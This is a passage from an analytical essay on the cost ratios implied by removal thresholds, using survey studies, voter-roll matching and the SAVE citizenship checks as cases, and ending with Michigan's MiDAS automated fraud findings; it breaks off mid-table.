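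Any removal threshold implies a cost ratio, whether or not the agency states one. To rule out false removals completely, the agency would need an infinite ratio. It could then remove people only when it was certain, and would have to keep many dead people on the roll.

The arithmetic in the reply is right, but it proves less than it seems to. A ratio worked out from a threshold describes how an agency acts, without showing that the agency is entitled to act that way. And many limits concern how officials treat each person, so they don't require a system free of errors. Officials can always obey a rule that nobody loses a registration until someone has examined that person's own records, even though they will sometimes reach the wrong conclusion. An agency can adopt rules of this kind first and use a cost ratio for the decisions that remain. (Courts may themselves weigh costs when they decide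 which procedures to require, as the US Supreme Court did in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.)

Limits can also guard against false retentions. Sunstein and Gosset (2020), in *Optimal Sludge?*, contrast a "consequentialist" view of eligibility checks, in which the numbers matter, with a "legalist" view, in which they don't. In their pilot survey, the overwhelming majority would let ineligible people receive benefits if that were necessary to reach eligible people, unless the number of ineligible recipients was very high. They conclude that most people reject the legalist position. If so, most people are willing to trade one error against the other, but the rate still has to be determined.

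### What people choose when they have to pick an error

*False positives and false negatives in distributive choices* (Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2016) reports an early experiment in which 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians each divided $16 among eight online workers. The researchers had offered workers a 15-minute task and the option of falsely reporting that they had done it, and 47% lied. Each participant saw two groups of four workers. Everyone in the first group had done the task, while the second contained zero to four cheaters. The participant could give $4 to each person in the first group and nothing to the second, or $2 to all eight.

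With three cheaters, paying everyone rewards three people who lied, while paying only the first group leaves one honest worker with nothing. If leaving an honest worker unpaid stands in for a false removal, those who pay everyone have a cost ratio of at least 3. With one cheater, paying everyone rewards one person who lied, while paying only the first group leaves three honest workers with nothing, so those who pay only the first group have a ratio of at most one-third.

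By this measure, about 64% of people had a ratio of at least 3, 18.5% had a ratio of at most one-third, and about 18% were in between. (The researchers' slides give 68.3% for the largest group, but the shares add up to 100% only with 63.8%, so two digits were probably swapped.) The 64% may be somewhat too high, because paying everyone also meant splitting the money equally, and some participants may have chosen it for that reason.

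The published study, *Second-Best Fairness* (Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2023), used a situation closer to a benefits claim. Its 26,500 participants in the United States and Norway decided whether to pay a worker who had claimed compensation meant only for workers who had not been offered work. The researchers varied what participants learned about the probability that the claim was false, according to a summary by HRZone. Most participants were again more concerned about denying a deserving worker than about paying an undeserving one. This view was more common in Norway than in the United States, and right-wing participants were more likely than others to worry more about undeserved payments.

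Most participants also felt strongly one way or the other, according to a news article from the business school where two of the researchers work (Folkestad, 2023, *FAIR paper published in American Economic Review*). A committee that compromised on a ratio near 1 would therefore satisfy few people.

Gaduh and colleagues measured preferences more indirectly. In late 2020 they asked more than 28,000 local administrators of Indonesia's cash-transfer programme and more than 19,000 recipients to rate the success of an imaginary programme from 1 to 10. In the basic version, 70% of the budget reached poor households, 15% was missing and 15% was unspent. Other versions changed these shares, which let the researchers calculate how much extra aid would make up for extra losses. On average, respondents accepted about $2.30 in extra losses for each extra $1 delivered, a cost ratio of about 2.3. The estimate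 is imprecise. The data are compatible with a ratio just below 1 for the whole sample and as low as 0.44 for recipients alone.

Mentioning that money was missing had a much clearer effect. Among administrators, it lowered the rating as much as a drop of 21 percentage points in the share of the budget delivered. The amount missing mattered far less. This fits poorly with the threshold formula, which assumes that ten false retentions are ten times as bad as one. If the public reacts mainly to whether any fraud exists, an agency that halves fraud by removing more people may get little credit, while each eligible person it removes loses just as much as before.

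People's preferences also depend on whether the errors have already happened. Rude and Shaddy (2024), in *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, told participants about a policy with two kinds of mistake, each affecting ten people. Some participants chose which mistake to prevent before the policy began, and others chose which to fix afterwards. The first experiment, with 296 people, described an unspecified punishment or reward. The second, with 917, used pay, car insurance and household water use. The table shows the share who chose to help people wrongly punished or denied a reward, rather than address cases where others were let off or rewarded undeservedly.

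| Experiment | Prevent beforehand | Fix afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First, punishments | 40% | 71% |
| First, rewards | 54% | 82% |
| Second, punishments | 47% | 87% |
| Second, rewards | 43% | 86% |

Beforehand, people were fairly evenly divided, as they would be if the typical cost ratio were about 1, but afterwards large majorities put the wronged person first. A forced choice shows which error people think is worse, but not how much worse, so the later ratio could be 2 or 200. Rude and Shaddy suggest that victims become more vivid once an error has happened, but differences in vividness accounted for only about 5% of the effect in their test. Whatever the cause, an agency that consults the public before it launches a removal programme will probably get a lower ratio than the same public would support once newspapers have found people like Nel.

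Surveys of the general public can also misrepresent the views of the people who bear the errors. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies that asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether faster decisions by AI would justify more wrongful rejections of benefit claims. In a representative US sample, people accepted an extra 2.4 percentage points of wrongful rejections for each week cut from an eight-week wait. In a British sample, about half of whom were claiming Universal Credit, people accepted an extra 5 points for each week cut from a four-week wait.

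In both studies, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be, even in the British study, where accurate guesses earned a small bonus. Telling people that a wrongly rejected claimant could appeal did not change the trade-offs they accepted.

In the third study, when choosing between two AI systems, claimants gave wrongful rejections about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, and speed about 51% less. The main difference was that claimants cared less about speed, so the result doesn't support the conclusion that they consider wrongful rejections worse than other people do. None of the studies yields a cost ratio, because participants never had to weigh wrongful rejections against payments to ineligible people.

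### Does accepting 192 ineligible people mean tolerance?

One survey comes close to measuring the ratio directly. Sebastian Jilke and Elizabeth Bell, two public-policy researchers, described it in *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?*, a 2026 article for Don Moynihan's newsletter. They and their colleagues asked 2,250 Americans to imagine that reducing paperwork would let 1,000 more eligible people receive benefits, along with some ineligible people. On average, respondents would accept about 192 ineligible recipients. Jilke and Bell conclude that the public is far more willing to accept some fraud than current policy debates suggest.

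Taken literally, the answer means almost the opposite. If 192 is the most that someone would accept, then 192 wrongful inclusions are as bad as 1,000 wrongful exclusions. The cost ratio is 0.19, so one ineligible recipient counts as much as about five eligible people who go without. An agency that applied this ratio to removals would cut off anyone who was more than 16% likely to be ineligible, a much lower standard of proof than a civil court uses.

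The disagreement is partly about the baseline. An answer of 192 is generous compared with zero tolerance but strict compared with an even trade, which would be 1,000. Another result from the same survey counts against general tolerance. Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility* reports that 1,021 respondents would vote against reducing the paperwork and 941 would vote for it, although more of the supporters were willing to pay extra tax for their choice. People may also like strict checks for their own sake. *Burden Without Backlash?* (Hansen and Halling, 2026) describes a Danish experiment in which stricter demands on claimants made the system seem fairer.

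Still, 0.19 is hard to accept as most people's real ratio. Anyone who held it should be willing to exclude up to 5,200 eligible people to keep out 1,000 ineligible ones, and few respondents would probably agree to that. The wording may have pushed answers down, because it gave 1,000 as the number of eligible people and spoke of "some" ineligible people who would "slip through", which suggests a smaller number. The method also seems to affect the answer a great deal, since most people's choices in Cappelen and colleagues' 2016 experiment reflected a ratio of at least 3.

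The response scale and the spread of answers would help to settle this, but neither Jilke and Bell's article nor Route Fifty's report gives them. If the scale stopped at 1,000, nobody could express a ratio above 1. An average of 192 could mean that nearly everyone answered about 192, or that 19% answered 1,000 and the rest zero. The strong and opposing views that Cappelen and colleagues found make something like the second pattern plausible, in which case hardly anyone would have given an answer close to a ratio of 0.19.

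Jilke and Bell also compare the result with food stamps (SNAP), where they put fraud at 1% or less and the share of eligible households without benefits at about 18%. This comparison is of limited use because the survey asked how many ineligible people to accept for each additional group of eligible ones, and the totals for an existing programme don't show how many of each a rule change would let in.

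Republicans' answers depended heavily on the programme's name. Asked about "welfare", they would accept about 3 ineligible people per 1,000 eligible ones, compared with 16 for SNAP and 107 for unemployment insurance. Democrats and independents gave consistent answers whatever the name.

The figure of 3 is odd. If one Republican in 30 had answered 100 and the rest had answered zero, the mean would have been above 3. So either nearly all of them answered close to zero, or the figure is not a simple mean. Taken literally, the figure also implies that a welfare programme does more harm than good if even 1% of its recipients are ineligible.

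These answers probably reflect more than a view about errors. A person who opposes welfare may see little harm when an eligible claimant goes without it, which lowers the ratio whatever they think about fraud. Jilke and Bell suggest that the word "welfare" makes some people think of fraud automatically. In Change Research's *The Fraud Prevention vs. Access Debate* (2026), a January 2026 poll of 1,348 registered voters, a majority believed that welfare fraud was common, with a sharp split between the parties. That belief should affect an estimate of how likely a claimant is to be ineligible, but not the cost ratio as well, or the agency will count it twice.

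### From admission to removal

Nearly all of these studies concern whether to pay or admit someone, and none covers removing people from a voter roll or stopping them from boarding a plane. Removal is probably worse for an eligible person than refusal, because someone already receiving a benefit may have signed a lease that depends on it, and a removed voter may not find out until they reach the polling place. A designer who borrows a ratio from an admission study will therefore tend to set the removal threshold too low.

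The studies are more useful for finding out which decisions depend on the ratio. Here are the three score bands from the earlier example, with several of the ratios above. The agency removes everyone in a band if the odds of ineligibility in that band exceed the cost ratio.

| Source of the ratio | Cost ratio | High band (25 to 1) | Middle band (1.9 to 1) | Low band (0.06 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
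| Republicans on "welfare" | 0.003 | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Republicans on unemployment insurance | 0.107 | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Average of the same survey | 0.19 | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| More likely than not | 1 | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Indonesian survey, per dollar | 2.3 | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Blackstone's maxim | 10 | Remove | Keep | Keep |

Every ratio from 0.107 to 10 leads to the same decisions about the high and low bands, so people who disagree about the ratio within that range could still agree on those decisions. They would disagree about the 460 people in the middle band, and the agency could reasonably send its investigators there first. The ratio from the answer about "welfare" is outside that range. If the agency used it, it would remove the low band too, cutting off 1,800 eligible people to catch 100 ineligible ones. With the ratio that Republicans gave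 for unemployment insurance, the agency would keep all 1,900 people in that band.

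## Voter rolls: removal by matching records

To find ineligible voters, election offices usually compare the roll with another list, such as deaths, felony convictions or changes of address, and flag anyone who seems to be on both. They rarely score voters by how likely they are to be ineligible. Matching has no visible threshold, and nobody has to state a cost ratio, but someone has to decide which records count as a match. A looser rule means removing people on weaker evidence.

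### How a match rule sets a threshold

The two lists often lack a shared identifier, so the software compares several weaker fields, usually first name, last name and date of birth, and sometimes an address or the last four digits of a Social Security number. An exact rule requires every field to agree, while a loose rule tolerates differences such as Jon for John, or a day and month in the wrong order. Because clerks make typing errors and people change their names, an exact rule would miss many people who are on both lists.

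However, a loose rule also produces more coincidental matches. Suppose a woman who has died is still on a roll of 10 million voters. If one voter in 1,000 has her last name, and one in 200 of those has her first name, about 50 other voters share both names. The table shows what happens as the rule requires more fields to agree. It assumes that one voter in 60 shares her birth year, that one in 20,000 shares her full birth date, and that the fields are independent.

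| Fields that must agree | Other voters expected to match | Odds that a match is the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | 50 | 1 to 50 |
| Full name and birth year | 0.83 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Full name and birth date | 0.0025 | 400 to 1 |
| Full name, birth date and last four digits | 0.00000025 | 4 million to 1 |

An office with a cost ratio of 10 could act on a match of name and birth date, but not on a match of name and birth year. If it set its software to ignore the day and month, it would lower its threshold from odds of 400 to 1 to about 1 to 1. Fellegi and Sunter set out the general theory in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Each field that agrees multiplies the odds by how many times more often it agrees for two records of one person than for records of two strangers. The designer then chooses the odds at which to declare a match, and can send pairs in a middle range to clerks.

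These odds are averages, and they are much worse for common names. If 2,000 other voters share the woman's name, the odds that a match on name and birth date is correct are only 10 to 1. If she was never on the roll, every match is a mistake.

Outdated records cause a different kind of error, in which the software finds the right person but is wrong about them. This happened to Anthony Nel, whose Social Security file predated his citizenship. In Iowa, officials flagged more than 2,000 voters on the basis of outdated motor-vehicle records, according to Democracy Docket, a news site that campaigns on voting rights. Comparing more fields doesn't prevent this error, because it only makes officials more confident that the outdated record belongs to the voter.

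### Florida's felon list

Before the 2000 election, Florida deliberately chose a loose matching rule. State law required its Division of Elections to hire a private company to look for ineligible voters, including people who had lost the right to vote through a felony conviction. The US Commission on Civil Rights investigated the resulting list in *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election* (2001). The state had told the contractor, DBT Online, to accept last names that were only 80% alike, and first and middle names in either order, so that Deborah Ann could match Ann Deborah.

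DBT's project manager warned that this would produce false positives. A lawyer for the state replied that the state wanted to capture more names that might not be matches and let county election supervisors make the final decision. A DBT vice-president later testified that the state had wanted more names on the list than the company had verified as belonging to felons.

A loose first screen is defensible if a proper check follows, but Florida's counties handled the list in very different ways. Some supervisors declined to use it, while others wrote to the people on it and left them to show they were eligible. One supervisor, Linda Howell of Madison County, was on the list herself.

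The commission's figures for Miami-Dade County are detailed enough to calculate a break-even ratio. The county's 1999 list had 5,762 names. Of these people, 327 appealed successfully, and officials later found another 485 who had regained their voting rights or should never have been listed, for a total of 812 known errors, or 14% of the list. Even if the other 4,950 people were all ineligible, the break-even ratio was only 6.1, so anyone who accepted Blackstone's ratio of 10 should have opposed removing the whole list. The true ratio was probably lower, because this count includes eligible people who never appealed as correct matches.

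### Crosscheck and coincidental matches

Exact matching can also produce serious errors when the lists are large enough. Kansas ran the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program to find people who were registered, or had voted, in two states. The program compared its member states' rolls and reported pairs of registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth.

Matching records by name and birth date is difficult because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. For example, 1,000 people with the same full name form 499,500 pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, about 27 of those pairs will share a birth date by chance. A program that compares tens of millions of voters will therefore find many pairs of different people with the same name and birth date.

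*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election. An audit suggested that the true rate might be lower, because poll workers sometimes record the wrong person as having voted. The paper also used data from states that shared partial Social Security numbers to test a proposal to clean the rolls by removing the older registration when two had the same name and birth date. It found that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote prevented.

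This makes the break-even ratio 1/300, or about 0.003. To support the rule, someone would have to think a double vote is at least 300 times as bad as losing a legitimate one. Of the ratios in the previous section, only the Republican answers about "welfare" are that low.

The calculation covers only registrations that someone used to vote. Many of the older registrations in these pairs probably belonged to people who had moved, and removing those does no harm. Some wrongly removed voters might also notice in time to register again. Neither point justifies the rule, because an office could remove the unused registrations by asking people whether they had moved.

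### Wisconsin voters wrongly flagged as movers

Moving house has a far higher base rate than double voting, and flags for movers are usually right. The remaining errors can still be unevenly distributed.

In *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (2021), Huber, Meredith and colleagues studied errors in how Wisconsin identified voters who had moved. The state used government records to find voters who might have moved, and sent them postcards asking them to confirm their address. It listed those who did not respond in special poll books, which the researchers obtained through public-records requests. At least 4% of the people listed went on to vote at the address where they were registered. Minority registrants were twice as likely as white registrants to do so.

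If 4% of the flags were wrong, the break-even ratio would be 24. But the 4% counts only wrongly flagged people who voted. If half of the flagged people who hadn't moved stayed home on election day, 8% of the flags were wrong and the ratio was 11.5. The racial gap also means that the same match rule flagged some voters on weaker evidence than others. If, say, 3.5% of flags were wrong for white registrants and 7% for minority registrants, the break-even ratios would be about 28 and 13. An office with a cost ratio of 20 would then be justified in removing all the flagged white registrants but not all the flagged minority registrants.

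The harm in Wisconsin itself was smaller than one might infer from these numbers, because flagged voters stayed in the poll books and could still vote after confirming their address.

### How federal law protects voters from hasty removal

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 does not mention a cost ratio, but its procedures have a similar effect. It requires states to make a reasonable effort to remove people who have died or moved away. Unless a voter confirms a move in writing, the state must first send a notice with a prepaid reply card. If the voter doesn't reply, the state has to wait until they have also failed to vote in two federal general elections, which takes between two and four years. (Wisconsin is exempt because it lets people register at the polls.)

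Waiting gives the state better evidence of who has moved. Suppose 1,000 flagged people ignored the notice, of whom 900 have moved and 100 have not. If the state removed them all at once, the break-even ratio would be 9. If it waits for two elections and 70 of the 100 who stayed vote in at least one, those 70 keep their registrations. The state then removes 900 movers and 30 eligible voters, which raises the ratio to 30. The wait also leaves 900 out-of-date names on the rolls for a few years, but this does little harm because few people vote under an address they have left.

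The protection is weaker when a state sends the notice because someone has not voted. Ohio sent notices to people who had not voted for two years, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that this did not violate the act. Swift and Loving (2026) report that 19 states have since adopted some version of this process. They analysed changes to more than 35.5 million registration records and found that states where the process is mandatory identify possible movers less accurately. This is to be expected, because a person who seldom votes but has never moved gets a notice for not voting and then loses their registration for still not voting. The two-election wait adds little evidence that such a person has moved, because their voting habits explain both absences.

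The act also requires states to finish any systematic removal programme at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. After that, they can still remove people who ask to be removed, have died or have lost the vote through a conviction, and they can act on an individual investigation. The cutoff applies to mass removals however accurate they are. A designer could instead raise the cost ratio gradually as the election approaches, since false removals do more harm closer to it.

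The two-election wait applies only to people who may have moved, so a state can remove a suspected noncitizen much sooner. Texas allows only 30 days for a reply. The wait would not work well for citizenship, because voting at an address suggests that someone still lives there but not that they are a citizen. The 90-day rule, however, does cover systematic removals of suspected noncitizens, as a federal appeals court held in *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014).

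### How SAVE checks citizenship

Until 2025, SAVE was of little use to election offices because it charged a fee, checked one person at a time and needed an immigration number they rarely had (Friedman and Orey, 2026, *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*). In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dropped the fee, allowed bulk uploads and connected SAVE to Social Security records. This let states check their whole rolls, including voters born in the United States.

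*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, a 2026 D.C. Circuit order, describes how a query works. The election office submits each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. DHS passes these to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its own files and returns a separate true-or-false result for the number, the name and the birth date. It also returns yes-or-no indicators for whether the person is a citizen, was born abroad or has died. If a partial number produces no match, the office gets a message asking for the full one.

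*Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026) gives the government's account of what happens when the Social Security file matches but does not confirm that the voter is a living citizen. If an immigration number is available, SAVE automatically checks 16 other federal systems. If those do not confirm citizenship either, an analyst reviews the case by hand, using paper records if necessary. SAVE prompts the election office to ask the voter for proof only if that review also fails to confirm citizenship.

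According to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*, as of December 2025 SAVE could not search DHS files without an immigration number, which Social Security records often lack. Many results therefore came from Social Security data alone.

The Social Security Administration's citizenship data can be years out of date, since people don't have to tell the agency when they become citizens. The D.C. Circuit cites a statement from one naturalised citizen who tried and failed to update their file before the November 2025 elections. The agency had cautioned that its citizenship information was accurate for its own purposes but might not be current for others. DHS had also warned that gaps in the data could produce false results.

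SAVE has no score and no adjustable threshold. Sauer emphasises that it never reports that a person is not a citizen, only that it could not confirm that they are. The state decides what happens next. The Campaign Legal Center reports that Missouri told its counties to suspend the registrations of flagged voters. An eligible voter there could therefore be blocked before anyone looked at their file.

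### How many flags are wrong

According to FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026), SAVE identified about 10,000 potential noncitizens among some 49 million registrations, or about one in 4,900, in states that used it over roughly the previous year.

The best estimate of how many SAVE flags are wrong comes from a report that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published on 7 December 2026. SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and 22% of those flagged turned out to be citizens (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens*). SAVE therefore wrongly flagged about one in 25,000 of the voters it checked. The detailed data came from four jurisdictions, according to Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, an article for the election news site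 Votebeat. The article's statement that SAVE misidentified "at least one in five American voters" applies only to the voters it flagged.

If 22 of every 100 flags are wrong, the break-even ratio is 78/22, or about 3.5. Local figures give similar or lower ratios.

| Place | Voters flagged | Share found to be citizens | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four jurisdictions | 0.018% of those checked | 22% | At most 3.5 |
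| Texas | 2,724 | More than a fifth | Below 4 |
| One Texas county, probably Travis | 97, if it is Travis | About a quarter | About 3 |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half | Below 1 |

All of these are probably overestimates, because some cases are never resolved. Suppose that out of 100 flagged people, 22 prove to be citizens, 48 noncitizens, and 30 never answer. Counting all 30 as noncitizens gives the ratio of 3.5 noncitizens to citizens. If the 30 divide in the same proportions as everyone else, the ratio falls to 2.2, and if all 30 are citizens, it is 0.92. Stella writes that the Bipartisan Policy Center thinks the true share of citizens is probably above 22%. An office that removes people for not replying and then records them as noncitizens will make SAVE look more accurate than it is.

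In Texas, more than a fifth of the 2,724 flagged voters, or at least 545, were citizens. That is more than twice the limit of 247 calculated earlier for a cost ratio of 10.

The figure of about a quarter comes from evidence about one county that the plaintiffs presented in the D.C. Circuit case, according to Biometric Update's *Rapid expansion of DHS's citizenship database raises new election concerns*. If the county is Travis, where 97 people were flagged, about 24 of them were citizens. Accounts of the 97 can differ without contradicting each other, because one may count everyone who was flagged, another those whose citizenship appeared in state records, and another those who had proved it by a later date. The number of known citizens can only grow as more evidence arrives, so an early count is a minimum.

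The county clerk in Boone County, Brianna Lennon, told the Texas Tribune that the errors were obvious as soon as she checked the registration forms. The second person on her list had registered at his own naturalisation ceremony, with help from a member of her staff. DHS later had to correct the results it had given to at least five states.

### Why 98% accuracy is compatible with 22% wrong flags

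U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that runs SAVE, reports a much better figure. According to The Washington Times (2026), SAVE's accuracy fell from 99% to 98%, and the agency cut its target from 99% to 97%. A reader could easily take the 98% to mean that only 2% of flagged voters are citizens.

But The Washington Times explains that the figure applies to manual checks, and that the errors are people whom those checks wrongly identify as noncitizens. A check that correctly confirms someone's citizenship counts as a success, even though that person never appears among the flagged voters. If most people checked manually are citizens, there will be many such successes.

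In an invented example, analysts make 10,000 manual checks, of 9,291 citizens and 709 noncitizens, and identify every noncitizen correctly. The example shows how the two percentages can both be right.

| Accuracy of manual checks | Citizens wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 12% | 7.1 |
| 98% | 200 | 22% | 3.5 |
| 97% | 300 | 30% | 2.4 |

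In the table's example, cutting the target by two points triples the number of citizens wrongly flagged and reduces the break-even ratio by two-thirds. A target for the share of flags that are wrong would be far more useful to election offices deciding what they can safely do with a flag.

According to The Washington Times, USCIS said the most common errors involve two groups: people born abroad as citizens who never obtained an official record, and people who came as permanent residents and became citizens automatically through a parent. Nel belongs to the second group. A place with many people in these groups can expect a higher rate of wrong flags than the national average, even if SAVE works the same way there.

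### Looser comparisons and hurried reviews

According to the Cato Institute (2026), homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin wrote to California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in July 2026, alleging that hundreds of thousands of noncitizens were on their rolls. The administration put the total at 250,000. Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) report in *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* that DHS later acknowledged the inflation, and that it indicated in its messages to the states that the data were preliminary.

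Even a low mismatch rate can make many citizens appear to be noncitizens. Amy O'Hara, who used to run the Census Bureau's centre for research on administrative records, raised this risk about a different document, an unsigned Census Bureau report on noncitizen voting, in OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026). If a comparison linked 1% of voters to the wrong person's record, and 7% of those records belonged to noncitizens, it would wrongly flag 700 voters per million as noncitizens. By comparison, Utah checked more than 2 million voter records in April 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones, according to Friedman and Orey, a combined rate of about 26 per million.

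Careful review could remove most of these errors, but only if reviewers have time. An anonymous whistleblower alleged that DHS had diverted USCIS staff to an "Unlawful Voter Initiative" and set them a quota of 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes each, according to a letter from Senator Padilla's office (2026). Even at that pace, one officer would need 6,250 working days to review 250,000 people. Such a quota makes human review less useful, because the quickest way to finish a case is to accept what the database shows.

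### The case for checking

States still have reason to look for noncitizens on their rolls, because some do get registered, often through an official's mistake. Democracy Docket reports that a clerical error in Oregon's system for registering people through the driving-licence agency added 1,822 people to the roll, and that 38 noncitizens voted in 2024. Officials said those voters believed they were lawfully registered.

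The Public Interest Legal Foundation (2025), which campaigns for stricter list maintenance, argues in a letter to DHS that finding such errors can also protect the noncitizens, who could be prosecuted for voting. It cites South Dakota, where a fault at the licensing agency automatically registered noncitizens and state officials used SAVE to help correct the error. In Arizona, the Yavapai County Recorder's *My Experience Using SAVE* describes finding active voters whose motor-vehicle records had changed, without the office's knowledge, to show them as noncitizens, as well as dead voters whom other checks had missed. The recorder was still investigating what the results meant, so they are better evidence of gaps in the records than of ineligible voters.

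States also have a legal duty to keep their rolls accurate, and the old version of SAVE made that hard. Sauer reports that the rebuilt system handled more than a million requests a day, including checks for public benefits.

Nissenbaum reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE works poorly as the sole judge of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. Jack Friedman, the report's lead author, said that SAVE can confirm the citizenship of most voters, but its noncitizen results need careful vetting with other information. The arithmetic supports using SAVE as a screen. On a roll of a million voters, a flag rate of 0.018% would leave about 180 people to investigate. If each case took an hour, one clerk could finish in less than five weeks, and the other 999,820 voters would not have to find a passport or birth certificate.

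With a cost ratio of 10, a 78% chance that someone is a noncitizen is ample reason to open their file but not enough to cancel their registration.

Even a good screen can flag more citizens than noncitizens where noncitizens are very rare. If SAVE wrongly flagged one voter in 25,000 on a roll the size of Utah's, it would flag about 80 citizens, compared with the 52 noncitizens and likely noncitizens Utah found. The actual number of wrong flags would depend on how many of the state's citizens were born abroad, but an office should not assume that the national precision figure applies to its own list.

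Better data would reduce both kinds of error. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) argues that states can protect both access and integrity if they base list maintenance on good evidence. It also found that policymakers had given little thought to protections for flagged voters. Stella writes that in a second report, from December 2026, the centre recommended that Congress adapt another system, Help America Vote Verification, which the Social Security Administration created in 2004 to check new registrations. The centre thinks an adapted version could be more accurate than SAVE, but the system does not currently check citizenship. If it relied on the same Social Security files, someone would still have to update them.

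### The fight over SAVE in court

The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, sued over the rebuilt system in September 2025, together with a privacy group and several citizens. On 22 June 2026 a federal district court set the new system aside, ruling that DHS had no legal authority for the changes and that they violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act.

The government then faced conflicting orders. To settle a lawsuit by Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, it had promised to keep the main new features, and on 7 July a court in Florida ordered it to honour the settlement. Sauer writes that DHS restored some features for those four states and left them off for everyone else.

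On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the district court's ruling during the appeal, mainly because the government had raised its central arguments too late. The judges also saw no need for "allocating the risk of error to citizens eligible to vote" rather than to states that would temporarily lose the new features. Those states had maintained their rolls for decades without them.

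The government argued that SAVE itself removes nobody, so any harm to voters comes from the states. The majority answered that the states' response was predictable. They pointed to Texas, where officials had demanded proof of citizenship from citizens SAVE had misclassified, and had cancelled some of their registrations. Judge Gregory Katsas, who dissented, thought the system was probably lawful and that the balance of harms favoured keeping it running.

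CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026) reports that the Court sided with the government on 25 September, by six votes to three. Its order lets states use the rebuilt system for now, without settling whether it is lawful. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reports that election experts expected little immediate effect on the November midterms. The election was 39 days away, and federal law bars systematic removals in the 90 days before an election.

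That protection may not last, because the Supreme Court is also due to hear a Republican case seeking to allow removals shortly before an election, according to Stella's outlet, Democracy Docket. If the challengers win, a state could run its whole roll through SAVE in October and cancel registrations when flagged citizens have the least time to find their papers.

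## Benefits: removal by fraud rules and risk scores

Benefits agencies mostly look for ineligible claimants in one of two ways. Some use a fixed rule that compares two sets of records and treats a mismatch as a sign of fraud. Others train a model on past investigations, score claimants by how closely they resemble people whom investigators caught, and investigate the highest scorers first.

A claimant can qualify for a benefit one fortnight and not the next, and can receive too much money without lying. A system can therefore be wrong about whether the agency overpaid someone, or about whether that person meant to deceive it. The second mistake can do far more harm, because the law often punishes fraud heavily.

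### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan had reason to worry about false retentions. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency commissioned a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which decided fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015.

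The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* describes how the MiDAS program worked, based on a complaint by people it had accused. MiDAS divided a claimant's income for a quarter equally among the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would attribute $500 to every week, including the seven for which she truthfully reported no income, and flag her.

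MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and gave her ten days to answer. Because the system searched six years of old claims, she might have stopped using the account. One question asked whether she had intentionally given false information to get benefits. If she chose the wrong answer or did not reply, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. She had 30 days to appeal, but some claimants learned of the finding only after the deadline.

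This was an even weaker check than the letters that Texas counties sent to voters. A voter who ignored a letter had at least failed to prove their citizenship, whereas under MiDAS an unread message counted as proof of intent to commit fraud.

*How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* (Gilman, 2020) reports that the number of accusations rose fivefold. Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and decided that 20,965 of them, or 93%, did not involve fraud. That leaves 1,462 correct findings, so the break-even ratio was 1,462/20,965, or about 0.07. Anyone defending the findings as a whole would have to think that missing one fraud was at least 14 times as bad as accusing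 one innocent person.

The penalty made that position even harder to defend. The state lost $2,000 if MiDAS missed a $2,000 fraud, but a person wrongly accused of the same fraud owed $10,000. Counting only this money, the cost ratio was 5, about 70 times the break-even ratio. Associated Press (2017) reported that the penalty was fixed in state law and the agency could not lower it alone. The agency also did not have to reduce false findings to protect its budget. According to the complaint, its contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016.

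The first review covered fewer than half of the flagged cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for all the cases that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
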